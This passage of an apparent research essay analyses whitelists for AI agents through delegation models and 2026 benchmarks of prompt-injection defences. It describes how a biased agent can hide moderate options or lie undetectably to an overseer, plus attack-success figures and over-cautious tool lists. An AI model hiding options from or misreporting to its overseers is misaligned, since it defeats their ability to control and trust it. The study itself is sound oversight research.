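3. The agent proposes one candidate, and the overseer never sees the others. A self-interested agent proposes the eligible candidate with the highest y.
4. If the proposal is eligible, she adopts it. Otherwise both get nothing.

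Let x* be the value to the overseer of the best of the n candidates, which is what she would get if she could search through them herself. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can always secure at least half of x* on average by accepting any proposal worth more to her than some threshold θ, however badly the agent's interests conflict with hers. For some distributions, she must also accept proposals worth exactly θ.

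The proof sets θ at the median of x*, so that the best candidate beats the threshold half the time. Whenever any candidate beats it, the agent has something eligible to propose and she gets at least θ, which is worth θ/2 on average. She also gets whatever the proposal is worth above θ. For each candidate, there is at least a one-in-two chance that none of the others qualifies, and if that candidate then does, the agent has no alternative to proposing it. So she collects on average at least half of every candidate's possible surplus:

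E[overseer's value] ≥ ½ (θ + Σ E[max(xᵢ − θ, 0)]) ≥ ½ E[x*].

The last step follows because the best candidate can't be worth more than θ plus all the surpluses together.

In general, no rule can guarantee the overseer more than half of what she would average by searching herself. Suppose almost every candidate is worth 1 to her, but one search in 1,000 also turns up a candidate worth 1,000, and the agent prefers the ordinary ones. If she accepts ordinary candidates, the agent picks one and she gets 1. If she accepts only candidates worth 1,000, she gets one in every 1,000 searches, which also averages 1. Searching herself, she would average about 2.

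The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the agent's preferences are unrelated to hers and both values vary continuously. If she can also see what the proposal is worth to the agent, the guarantee approaches 74.5% for large n.

The overseer doesn't need to have thought of any of the candidates, so the result covers novel actions. To set the threshold, she needs to know roughly how good the best of n candidates tends to be. Above all, she must be able to tell what the proposal is worth to her once she sees it. In the payment outage, she would have to find out whether the warehouse connection is secure, which may be the hardest part of the repair.

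A second version of the model is closer to an ordinary whitelist. The overseer can name every option in advance, and the agent only has to find out which ones are feasible. A suitable list of names then guarantees the overseer half of what she could get by searching herself, net of investigation costs. Names are enough for this guarantee if she knows all the options, but a criterion can also cover options she has never heard of.

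### Ten candidates and a hundred

To see how much the choice can matter, suppose the agent finds n = 10 candidates, and each one's value to the overseer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent shares her preferences and chooses freely, it picks the best of the ten, which is worth n/(n + 1) ≈ 0.909 on average.

Now give the same loyal agent a list of names that covers a random tenth of all possible options, so that each candidate has a probability q = 0.1 of being listed. With K listed candidates, the best of them is worth K/(K + 1) on average, and there is a 35% chance that K is zero and the agent can do nothing. Averaging over K gives

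1 − (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1)q) = 0.376.

A threshold does much better, even when the agent's preferences are unrelated to the overseer's. At least one candidate exceeds the threshold with probability 1 − θⁿ, and the agent's favourite among those that do is worth (1 + θ)/2 on average. The product of these two terms peaks at about 0.83, near θ = 0.72. This is well above Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee because their bound has to hold for much less favourable distributions.

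| Average value to the overseer | Loyal agent, n = 10 | Loyal agent, n = 100 | Indifferent agent, n = 10 | Indifferent agent, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Names covering a random tenth | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Threshold (0.72 for n = 10, 0.95 for n = 100) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

With ten candidates, the overseer does better with an indifferent agent and a good criterion than with a loyal agent and an incomplete list of names. If the agent is loyal, the threshold leaves her slightly worse off, because sometimes no candidate meets it and she loses one that would have been worth having.

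With 100 candidates, the loyal agent gets 0.90 under the random list and 0.99 without it, so an agent that searches better loses less to the list. The better agent lost more in the earlier calculation for long tasks, which assumed that a fixed share of unlisted steps had substitutes. Here, a more capable agent finds more substitutes.

This depends on which options the list omits. A competent overseer lists good options, and if the list held the best tenth of them, the loyal agent would average 0.62 with ten candidates and 0.99 with 100. But the best options may be ones she has never heard of. If the list instead held every option worth less than 0.6 and none worth more, the loyal agent would average 0.51 with ten candidates and 0.59 with 100. Both averages are 0.40 below free choice, so searching longer doesn't reduce the loss.

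The threshold figures assume that the judge never makes mistakes. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly passes one in 20 of the candidates below 0.72, and that the agent prefers the ones wrongly passed. Each candidate then has a 3.6% chance of being bad and still passing. An agent that examines ten candidates finds at least one of these 31% of the time, and one that examines 100 does so 97% of the time. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, a bad proposal is at worst worthless, but a network change that exposes customers' card numbers does serious harm.

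## Delegation theory when the overseer does not know every action

The calculations so far assume that the overseer writes her list alone. In practice, she often asks the agent what a job involves or has a model draft the list. An agent that knows of more actions than she does can then shape the list by choosing what to mention. Economists have studied this problem with purchasing managers and financial advisers in mind, and one of their models includes a close counterpart of the hybrid design.

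### Holmström's delegation problem

The economist Bengt Holmström defined the basic problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). A principal hands a decision to an agent who knows more about the circumstances but wants something slightly different. She makes no payments that depend on the agent's choice, so she can influence that choice only through the set of actions she permits, which economists call the delegation set. A whitelist is a delegation set. If it is too small, the agent can't act on what it knows, and if it is too large, the agent can follow its own preferences against her interests.

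Suppose the shop's agent rents server capacity for the website each week, and hosting plans come in every size. The agent can forecast the week's demand d, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it prefers a plan of size d. The overseer can't forecast demand. She would want a plan of size d − β, where β = 0.2 is the agent's bias. Their preferences differ because she pays the bill and has instructed the agent only about how fast the pages load. Her loss each week is the square of the difference between the size of the plan the agent rents and the size she would have wanted.

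If she lets the agent choose freely, it overshoots by 0.2 every week and her loss is always 0.04. If she permits only one plan, the best choice is 0.3, the average of what she would want, but her average loss rises to 0.083 because the agent's forecast goes to waste. The best list lies in between and contains every plan up to a cap c. The cap matters only in weeks when demand exceeds it. Demand in those weeks averages (1 + c)/2, so the plan she would want averages (1 + c)/2 − β, and the best cap equals that average:

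c = (1 + c)/2 − β, which gives c = 1 − 2β = 0.6.

With this cap, her average loss falls to 0.0293, about a quarter less than under free choice. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that under a condition this example meets, no other rule does better than a cap, including rules that pick the permitted set at random.

The overseer can set the cap only if she knows how often each level of demand occurs. He et al. drop this assumption and look for the rule that minimizes her loss in the worst week. With a fixed list and a bias of 0.2, she can't do better than letting the agent choose freely, because any list that lets the agent respond to demand leaves some week in which it overshoots by the full 0.2. Drawing the list at random each week helps, but by their formula the worst loss only falls from 0.04 to about 0.039. The list is useful because she can predict the common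 cases, but it barely reduces her loss in the worst one.

### Permitting only what she can name

Auster and Pavoni add unawareness to Holmström's problem. Their principal doesn't know every action that is available, and she can permit only those she can name. The moves come in this order:

1. The agent reveals some actions to her, or none. It does not yet know the circumstances, so what it reveals gives her no hint about them.
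2. She chooses the permitted set from the actions she now knows.
3. The agent observes the circumstances and picks an action from the set.

A blacklist would leave the overseer exposed to actions she has never imagined. It would also give the agent no reason to tell her about any action, since she could then forbid it. Suppose she knows only the plans of size 0.3 and 0.9 and forbids the 0.9 plan. The agent can still rent a plan of almost any size, and her average loss stays at 0.04.

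Under a whitelist, the agent has to tell the overseer about an unfamiliar action to have any chance of using it. Whitelists therefore give the agent a reason to inform her, which is an advantage separate from blocking harm, but the agent will not necessarily tell her everything.

### Hiding the moderate options

If the agent reveals every plan, the overseer permits those up to 0.6, and in busy weeks the agent has to settle for less than it wants. Auster and Pavoni show that the agent can do better by hiding the plans around this cap, provided the overseer doesn't already know them. With β = 0.2, the agent hides the plans between 0.434 and 0.766 and reveals the rest.

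She now has to decide whether to add 0.766 to a list that otherwise stops at 0.434. The larger plan matters only in weeks when demand is above 0.6, because below that the agent prefers 0.434. In those weeks the plan she would want averages 0.6, which is equally far from both, so including 0.766 leaves her no worse off on average, and in the model she settles ties in the agent's favour. (An agent that didn't want to rely on the tie-break could instead reveal a plan just below 0.766, which she would strictly prefer to include.) Her permitted set becomes [0, 0.434] plus the single plan 0.766, which she would have left out if she had known about 0.6.

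The agent pays for this too, because in weeks of middling demand it can no longer rent the size it wants. If it hides every plan within a distance Δ of the cap, its own average loss is

[Δ³ + Δ³ + (2β − Δ)³] / 3.

The first term comes from weeks with demand just below the cap, when the agent has to use the smaller plan, which falls short of demand. The second comes from weeks just above the cap, when the larger plan is slightly too big. The third comes from the busiest weeks, when even the larger plan is too small. The loss is lowest where 2Δ² = (2β − Δ)², so Δ = 2(√2 − 1)β, or about 0.166.

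Hiding these plans cuts the agent's average loss from 0.0213 to 0.0073 and raises the overseer's from 0.0293 to 0.0363. Her list had reduced her loss by 0.0107 a week compared with free choice, and the agent's silence removes about two-thirds of that reduction. Auster and Pavoni apply the result to purchasing managers who choose from a list of approved products. A biased manager would propose products with fairly extreme features and not mention the moderate ones.

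Knowing just one plan in advance, the one of size 0.6, is enough for the overseer to prevent all this. She will then never permit a larger plan, so the agent does best by revealing everything. If the nearest plan she knows is 0.1 away from the cap, the agent can hide only plans that are less than 0.1 from the cap.

An overseer who sees a price list jump from 0.434 to 0.766 would probably ask what lies between them, and the trick would then fail. The model is more convincing when the missing actions don't lie on a scale she can see. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, give the example of a builder who knows that digging near a railway station may turn up an unexploded Second World War bomb. A buyer who has never thought of that possibility can't ask about it in her tender. The remark that the builder "may or may not" find a bomb is true whatever happens,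 so it contains no information in the usual sense, but once she has heard it she can ask every bidder how likely a bomb is and what it would cost.

The trick also fails against an overseer who is uncertain rather than unaware. If she could describe every possible plan and was unsure only which ones the hosting company sold, she would permit every plan up to her cap, including some that might not exist. The agent might still raise the cap a little by leaving her in doubt. A criterion such as "any plan up to 0.6" also defeats the trick if she can state and check it.

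### Asking after the list is written

An overseer who suspects that her list is incomplete can leave room to change it. Auster and Pavoni formalize this kind of hybrid design in the second half of their paper by adding a renegotiation stage. After observing the circumstances, the agent either picks an action from the list or proposes one that isn't on it. If it makes a proposal, the overseer either accepts it or holds the agent to the original list.

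In the model, the overseer accepts a new action only if she would have been glad to list it originally. When the agent proposes action x, she infers that it prefers x to everything on the list. Listing x would have changed the outcome in exactly those circumstances, so deciding whether to accept x is equivalent to deciding whether to list it. She therefore rejects any action she knew about and left off, and the agent gains only by proposing something new to her.

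In the hosting example, the principal accepts any plan between 0.434 and 0.766 and refuses anything larger. If the agent has hidden the same plans as before, her average loss falls from 0.0363 to 0.0333. Auster and Pavoni prove more generally that allowing requests can only help the principal whenever filling holes in a permitted set would benefit her, as long as her initial awareness is held fixed and she accepts every proposal that passes the test.

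The overseer gains from some requests and loses from others. If demand is 0.55, she wants a plan of size 0.35. Without requests, the agent would rent 0.434, which misses by 0.084, but if she accepts its proposal of 0.55, the miss is 0.2. If demand is 0.65, she wants 0.45. Without requests, the agent would rent 0.766, which misses by 0.316, so accepting its proposal of 0.65 reduces the miss to 0.2. She therefore loses from requests for plans between 0.434 and 0.6 and gains from requests for plans between 0.6 and 0.766. Each range contains half of the requests, but the gains are larger because her loss grows with the square of the miss.

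If she knew about all the plans, she could work out the week's demand from the exact size the agent asked for and refuse the bad half. But when the agent asks for 0.55, she does not know that it could have asked for 0.54 or 0.56. She can infer only that it prefers 0.55 to what is on the list, which is true over a wide range of demand. An overseer who approves an unfamiliar command is often in this position. She can compare it with the listed commands, but she does not know which other unlisted commands the agent passed over.

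### When the chance to ask makes her worse off

Because the agent knows from the start that it can later ask to use plans that aren't on the whitelist, it reveals less beforehand. Under a strict whitelist, it has to mention moderate plans or lose them for good. If it can ask, it can leave them out, wait to see the week's demand, and then propose the one it wants. It only needs the original list to include the largest plan it can get approved, and it achieves this by hiding as much as it can, limited only by what the overseer already knew.

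Let Δ be the distance from the cap to the nearest plan she knows at the start. The agent hides everything closer than that, gets the plan of size 0.6 + Δ onto the list, and fills in the rest by asking. It ends up able to rent any plan up to 0.6 + Δ, and her average loss is

(1 − 2β + Δ)β² + [β³ − (Δ − β)³] / 3.

The first term covers the weeks when the agent gets exactly the plan it wants, and the second covers the weeks when demand exceeds the largest plan it can have. Under a strict whitelist, the agent would never hide more than 0.166 on each side, however little the overseer knew.

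| Distance from the cap to the nearest plan she knows | Her average loss, strict whitelist | Her average loss, with requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0293 | 0.0293 |
| 0.1 | 0.0317 | 0.0310 |
| 0.2 | 0.0363 | 0.0347 |
| 0.3 | 0.0363 | 0.0383 |
| 0.4 | 0.0363 | 0.0400 |

She does better with requests if she knows a plan within about 1.21β of her cap (0.242 in this example), and better without them otherwise.

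Requests therefore hurt the overseer who knows least, who also has the most reason to want them, but the harm is small. At a distance of 0.3, requests raise her loss by about 5%, and even at 0.4 she is no worse off than with no list. She can reduce what the agent can usefully hide under either design by using a manual or price list to look up a few ordinary options near the point where she would want it to stop.

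### Clients who know less

Unawareness can also make a principal too generous. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study an investor who knows every investment but hasn't thought of every state the economy could be in. A financial expert knows every state, and prefers bolder investments than she does by an amount b. He can tell her about states she has missed before she decides what he may do.

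If b = 0.1 and states run from 0 (safest) to 1 (riskiest), an investor who knows the whole scale forbids a range of investments 0.4 wide at the bold end. An investor who has thought only of states between 0.4 and 0.5 forbids a range only 0.3 wide, from 0.25 to 0.55. She permits the bolder investments, those below 0.25, because the expert would never choose them in the states she can imagine, but he would choose them in a boom she hasn't imagined. In this case he does best by telling her nothing, whereas he would reveal every state to an investor who already knew a range at least 2b wide.

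Lei and Zhao acknowledge that this depends on how the investor breaks a tie. She permits the bold options because she thinks they make no difference, and a suspicious investor who left out every option she saw no use for would not make that mistake. Someone writing a whitelist can easily avoid the same mistake by removing any entry that looks harmless because the agent would never need it.

Some evidence suggests that experts treat less knowledgeable clients as these models predict. Auster and Pavoni (2022), in *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation*, surveyed 1,362 Italian retail investors about financial products they had bought between 2007 and 2017, and scored their knowledge with 17 yes-or-no items. Investors who scored one standard deviation higher reported about 21% more products on offer, after adjustment for income, wealth, risk appetite and the product they bought. They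 also rated the offer as about a quarter of a standard deviation less extreme.

I put little weight on the first result because 92% of the investors gave the same answer, that they had been offered one to five products. The second is based on how strongly investors agreed with two statements, one of which was that they had seen only very safe or very risky products. Investors who know little about finance may find ordinary products extreme, and a bank may show them fewer products to avoid confusing them. The survey is consistent with the theory, but it does not show that anyone hid anything.

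The 2022 paper also models competition between advisers. Some investors consult two advisers and hire the one who shows them more. The more likely investors are to consult a second adviser, the less advisers hide. Enough competition makes advisers reveal everything, provided that fully informed investors are still profitable for them. An overseer could apply this remedy by asking two agents what a job might require. This would work less well with two copies of the same model, because both may leave out the same things.

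### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

The model assumes that the principal fully understands an action as soon as she hears of it. That is reasonable for a hosting plan with a published price. In the payment outage, the agent can describe the warehouse connection to the overseer in one sentence, but she still won't know whether it is secure. Until she finds out, she can't apply her test for accepting proposals.

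An agent can also mislead her about an action it reveals. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a risky treatment that 40% of patients need. A designer gives an AI a new fact about each patient and asks how that fact relates to the need for treatment. The fact splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the worst case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment, but the AI reports that nobody there does and that two-thirds of the larger group do. The report matches the known 40% total, so the designer can't detect the lie and treats only patients who don't need it.

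The model treats review as no burden on the overseer, but real requests take up a person's time and can cause approval fatigue. In the table's third row, the agent makes a request in 40% of weeks, and the requests reduce the overseer's loss by 0.0017 a week on average, or about 0.004 per request. If the burden of answering a request is greater than 0.004, about a tenth of her loss from a week of free choice, she is better off with a strict whitelist.

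The model also covers only one decision, while an agent may work for the same overseer for months. Once the overseer has approved a plan of size 0.58, she knows it exists, and the agent can't get anything larger than 0.62 onto her next list. Each request thus reveals some of what the agent had hidden. An agent that anticipated this might not ask at all, and the overseer would then lose the benefit of the hybrid design without knowing it.

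Repetition can also help the agent. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study a principal who infers what an agent can do from its record and doesn't suspect that the agent has managed that record. Unlike Holmström, they allow payments. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the principal and costs the agent 40. If the principal can't check costs, the agent can act as though the job costs it 100, so the principal pays 100 and the agent keeps the entire gain of 60. An AI agent isn't paid, but its overseer also learns about its abilities mainly by watching it act.

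The most important assumption is that the agent is biased and also plans what to reveal, but an agent can do one without the other. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, six of eleven models often reached for a broad tool before they had tried all the narrow ones. This is a kind of bias, but nothing in the tests suggests that the models hid the narrow tools. If an agent favors large hosting plans but answers honestly when the overseer asks what is available, she can still use the full-awareness list, and her loss is 0.0293. Hiding some hosting plans adds about 0.007 to that loss under a strict whitelist, and at most 0.0107 when the agent can ask, so most of the loss comes from the bias.

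### If the agent is well-meaning

With β = 0, the agent wants what the overseer wants. The formulas then give a cap of 1 and no action the agent would gain by hiding, so it reveals every action it knows and the overseer permits them all.

Unawareness still causes trouble, because the agent may not know the actions beforehand either. Nobody could have told the shop's overseer to list the deletion of a lock file before the agent read the log. Suppose a well-meaning agent and its overseer are both at first unaware of the hosting plans between 0.4 and 0.8, and the agent discovers them only after the week begins. Under a strict whitelist, the agent has to take the nearest listed plan, and the overseer's average loss is 0.0053. If the agent can ask to use an unlisted plan, the loss disappears. Requests again arrive in 40% of weeks, but each now saves the overseer about 0.013, three times as much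 as with the biased agent. The chance to ask also gives the agent no reason to withhold anything.

An overseer should approve every request from an agent like this, so if she were sure she had one, she could drop the whitelist. She usually isn't sure, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that it can be rational to delegate to a somewhat misaligned agent if it performs well enough on the problems likely to arise. In the hosting example, letting the agent choose freely beats the best single plan the overseer could pick herself as long as the agent's bias is below about 0.29.

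Fudenberg and Liang assume more uncertainty about the AI, which may fully share the designer's goals or fully oppose them. The designer limits how many cases the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment, and the AI learns a fact that singles out 1% of patients, the AI can cause at most that 1% to receive treatment they don't need. Letting the AI affect a larger share of cases increases both the benefit from a good AI and the harm from a bad one. An overseer could likewise approve unlisted actions at first only for a few jobs where a mistake would do little damage.

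## Measured loss of task success under whitelists

In 2026, several researchers gave an agent the same tasks with and without a restriction and counted how many it finished. The loss ranged from none to three-quarters of the agent's successes, depending mostly on whether the tasks needed something the restriction excluded.

### AgentDojo and Toolathlon

Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores automatically. One of them, AgentDojo, has 97 short tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, travel booking and a bank. In one task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and what their email addresses are. According to Tiffany and colleagues, the agent has between 11 and 28 tools, depending on the setting, and most tasks take no more than five turns. AgentDojo plants attackers' instructions in the material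 the agent reads, and it scores the attack separately from the user's task.

Toolathlon has 108 tasks, which take dozens of turns. The agent works with local files and over 600 tools from 32 applications, including GitHub and Google Workspace. One task is to work out a walking route across a campus, and another is to compile interview feedback into a summary. When the agent finishes, a script checks its files and any outside services it has changed.

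### Tool lists and finer policies

Tiffany and colleagues used both benchmarks to compare three versions of each agent. The first had no policy, and the other two were under strict restrictions. The second could use only the tools on a list that a model wrote after reading the user's request, but it could call them with any arguments. The third had a Sapien policy, which can also fix the order of calls and tie their arguments to earlier results.

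Two of Google's Gemini models (3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) attempted all of AgentDojo. Toolathlon costs more to run, so only Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted all 108 of its tasks, and the comparison between models used a random sample of 20.

| | Tool list | Sapien policy |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks lost out of 97, compared with no policy | 0 to 2 | 1 to 5 |
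| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks with four models: runs completed (45 of 80 with no policy) | Fewer than with no policy for most models | 43 of 80 |
| Toolathlon, all tasks: attacks ruled out | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks: average time per task (548 seconds with no policy) | 577 seconds | 679 seconds |

The tool list barely reduced task success on the short tasks but did worse than no policy on the long ones, where the finer policy stayed close to the unrestricted agent. With Sapien, the agent completed one fewer task than the unrestricted agent on Gemini 3.8 Flash, two fewer on Opus 5, and one more on Sonnet 5 because the unrestricted agent had run out of turns. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The delay is clearer, since writing a Sapien policy took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task and about two-thirds of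 the running time on AgentDojo.

The attack figures describe a worst case. The researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether any sequence of permitted calls would achieve the attacker's goal. For Toolathlon, they wrote goals that use the same tools as the user's task, so a list of allowed tool names ruled out few of them. Most of the attacks that Sapien still allowed relied on the content of a message or file, which fixed rules can't judge.

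The agent failed some tasks under the tool list partly because the list must permit a sensitive tool completely or not at all. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrives by email. The model that wrote the tool list considered the tool for sending email but left it out as too dangerous, because the user hadn't asked for any emails and the tool could leak data. The to-do list required a reply, so the task failed. Sapien left that part of its policy open until the agent had read the to-do list, then let the agent send email only to the person who wrote the to-do list.

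Sapien's own failures often came from wrong guesses about the data. One policy checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Other policies left out a lookup tool the agent needed.

### What agents do after a refusal

On Toolathlon, agents whose list lacked a tool they thought they needed kept trying until they reached a limit of 200 retries. On AgentDojo, agents could see the list in their prompt and stopped without trying an unlisted tool. The software refused only one call in all the AgentDojo runs with tool lists. An overseer who judged these lists by the number of refusals would have missed almost all of the loss in task success. This weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people soon notice a missing permission.

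The tests also show roughly how often an agent can find an allowed alternative to a refused action. Sapien refused about two actions per Toolathlon task, and the agent resolved 84% of these refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, the agent followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call. Most of the 54 refusals blocked the change the user had asked for, such as a new amount for a scheduled payment, and no other tool could make it. Substitutes may therefore be common for the steps leading up to a change but rare for the change itself.

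Explaining why a call was denied might help the agent recover. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LeanGuard* with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Each business has a written policy, which might require the customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it. The researchers translated the rules that software can check into the proof language Lean, and LeanGuard denied any call that those rules didn't permit.

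Without a guard, agents completed 72.7% of tasks. With LeanGuard, they completed 68.9% when it refused actions without explanation, and 70.9% when its refusals named the broken rule and gave a hint. Only the drop to 68.9% is statistically significant. The two-point gain from explanations could also be due to chance (p = 0.13), but agents that received them made 719 blocked calls instead of 983, which suggests that the explanations helped.

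In return, LeanGuard blocked every call that its rules forbade. Without it, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs (2%). The share of runs with a known violation roughly equals the loss of task success, so whether LeanGuard was worth using depends on how much worse a forbidden refund is than an unfinished task.

A whitelist may reduce task success more if the agent can't see it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) used a small, formally verified operating-system kernel to enforce whitelists in AgentDojo's banking and Slack settings. Each whitelist contained exactly the functions in the benchmark's own solution, so it was sufficient for the task, but the model, gpt-4o-mini, still saw every function. Without an attack, the model completed 58% of tasks with the whitelist and 68% without it. A task could fail because the model tried a function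 it didn't need and the kernel blocked it.

That drop isn't statistically significant, but the test had only 37 tasks, each run three times. A study would need nearly 400 independent runs per design to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size at the usual 5% threshold. The benefit was much easier to detect because successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Alhindi calls these lists a best case, since someone writing a list without knowing the task in advance would probably permit more.

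### Live runs and replayed logs

The measured loss can depend on how researchers test a whitelist. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compared two kinds of evidence from the AgentDojo benchmark. The benchmark's published logs include live runs of an agent built on a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In some runs, a model first picked the tools that looked relevant to the task, and the agent could use only those. The agent completed 69.7% of 76 tasks with this filter and 67.1% without it, so the filter caused no measurable loss. It also cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 6.5%.

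For the other estimate, a newer model wrote a list of tools for each task, and Shavit checked the old logs of the unrestricted agent against it. A task counted as failed if the agent had made any call that wasn't on the list. By this measure, success fell to 60.1%. But a live agent might have finished the task another way if a call had been refused. Checking old logs also makes a list look safer than it is, because a hijacked agent might find another way to reach the attacker's goal.

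The lists omitted a tool that the agent had used in about 15% of the tasks without an attack, though the agent may not have needed it. Many of the blocked calls only read information, such as the messages in a chat channel. When Shavit let the agent use any tool that only reads the user's own data, the share of tasks with a blocked call fell from 16.2% to 8.8%, and the list stopped just as many attacks at the harmful step. The list still had to restrict fetching web pages, because a web address can carry private data out.

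Limiting the order of calls was a worse tradeoff. Added to a list that already limited tools and arguments, these limits reduced the rate of successful attacks by 2.2 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of tasks with a blocked call, from 16.2% to 31.1%.

The attack figures from the old logs may overstate how much a whitelist protects newer agents. In a small trial, an undefended GPT-5.2 agent followed the planted instructions in none of 20 runs. A whitelist can't reduce that number, although it might still stop an attack designed for the newer model.

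### Refusing or asking

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tested two versions of the same restrictions, one strict and one interactive, on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The restrictions limit which kinds of action the agent may take and what it may act on. They also forbid some combinations, such as reading a confidential document and then sending an email outside the company. Actions with a large potential impact also need a person's approval. The strict version refuses those actions, while the interactive version simulates the approval.

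The tests covered 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack. The agent's completion rate on users' tasks was 13.9 percentage points lower under the strict version than with no restriction, and 8.6 points lower under the interactive version. Approval recovered less than two-fifths of the loss. Most of the remaining refusals came from rules that gave the agent no way to ask for approval, so a hybrid design that sent every refusal to a person might recover more.

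The results also differed between settings. In banking, the agent completed 68.8% of tasks with no restriction, 50.0% under the strict version and 58.8% under the interactive one. In travel booking, the strict version lowered the completion rate by only four percentage points, and approval in the interactive version restored all four.

A real deployment would probably lose more task success than this. Muruaga used trial runs to find and correct errors in the rules before the final runs, whereas an overseer often first applies the rules to a new kind of job when the job matters. The simulated approver also answered without delay.

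To measure the benefit, Muruaga ran a separate test that inserted the attacker's call directly into the agent's work. Without the restrictions, attempts to steal data or money succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the setting. With them, none succeeded. The success rate of destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.

### A list with no permission to make changes

The lists and rules in these tests suited a particular task or business. Someone who writes a single list before knowing what work will arrive may leave out a whole kind of action. Sankar and colleagues tested an extreme case on DTap, a benchmark that measures how well agents resist attacks. They let agents read a customer's own records and public data but not change anything. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

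| Model | Success with no restriction | Success when read-only | Share of successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 20.2% | 10.3% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31.9% | 11.3% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.8% | 11.7% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.4% | 12.8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.9% | 18.1% | 24% |

The earlier calculation for long tasks assumed that a whitelist removes the same proportion of every agent's successes, so a better agent loses more tasks. Here the better agents mostly lost a larger proportion too. The smallest model may have succeeded mainly at simple lookups, which the restriction didn't affect.

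The loss also depended on the type of work. Telecoms tasks rarely required changes, and success there stayed at about 75%. In travel, finance and law, tasks that required changes failed. The restriction cut the success rate of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%, but where the work requires changes, much of that protection comes from preventing the agent from completing its tasks.

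### When fewer tools improve results

A short list can also help an agent. Each tool's description takes up space in the model's prompt, and each extra tool gives the model another chance to choose wrongly. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) kept a set of office tasks the same and increased the number of visible tools from 8 to 128. The extra tools resembled the right ones but never returned a record. Across 21 combinations of model and settings, success fell by 12.3 percentage points, or by 17.5 if the extra tools stayed visible after the agent's first useful call.

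Much of the 12.3-point loss occurred because the extra tools caused models to hit a limit on reply length. In the six combinations that hit this limit most often, success fell by 43.7 points as the tool menu grew. When the researchers allowed replies 16 times as long, the drop shrank to 2.7 points.

Training can determine whether extra tools help or hurt. In *TimeART* (2026), a model without special training answered 43.5% of time-series questions correctly with 5 tools and 40.3% with 21. A model trained to use the tools improved from 48.5% to 57% with the same increase. For scientific problems, *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) reports no consistent gain from expanding a library of 100 tools to 500, partly because similar tools make it harder for the software to find the right one when it searches the library.

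The choice of tools on a whitelist matters more than their number. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested agents that diagnose software faults. Removing access to team discussions and feature specifications made no significant difference, but the agents did noticeably worse without the tool that reads logs. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) similarly concludes that agents that use websites need tools that together cover what users commonly want.

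A short whitelist can also leave an agent largely unrestricted if one of its entries is broad. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex both with their usual tools and with only a tool that runs code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. Using the single tool cut running costs by about a fifth to a quarter in two of the four comparisons, with no clear difference in the others.

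Average success can hide a loss on unusual problems. *AlphaDiana* (2026) describes an agent that made four attempts at each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Without descriptions of its tools, it gave 116 correct answers out of 120, compared with 104 when it had the descriptions. But it failed all four attempts at one problem without the descriptions, and solved every problem at least once with them. Someone who can check the answers might therefore prefer the agent with the descriptions, despite its lower average.

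None of these gains requires a whitelist. Software can show the model a short list of tools and let it look up others when it needs them. This avoids most of the clutter without blocking a tool that turns out to matter.

A whitelist does help if the overseer wants the agent to do no more than she asked. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, gave seven models requests that involved private data, such as "check my balance". The models called about 0.7 unnecessary tools per request. Listing exactly the tools each request needed in the prompt removed nearly all of these extra calls, and the models still called the tools they needed. When the list also included unnecessary tools, the models called those too, roughly in proportion to their number.

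Some of the extra calls were useful, though. People who reviewed 340 extra calls considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted. After vague requests, the wanted share was 16%. Removing the wanted calls counts as an improvement on the benchmark, but users lose help they would have liked.

### What the benchmarks leave out

AgentDojo and Toolathlon use tasks with known solutions that rely on the supplied tools, so that their software can score the results. In the Sapien tests, the model that wrote each list first read the documentation for those tools. It could wrongly judge a tool unnecessary or dangerous, but it never had to list an action that the documentation didn't mention. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the premise that valuable work needs novel actions. The payment outage would fit badly into such a benchmark because its solution depends on an old connection that nobody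 thought to list.

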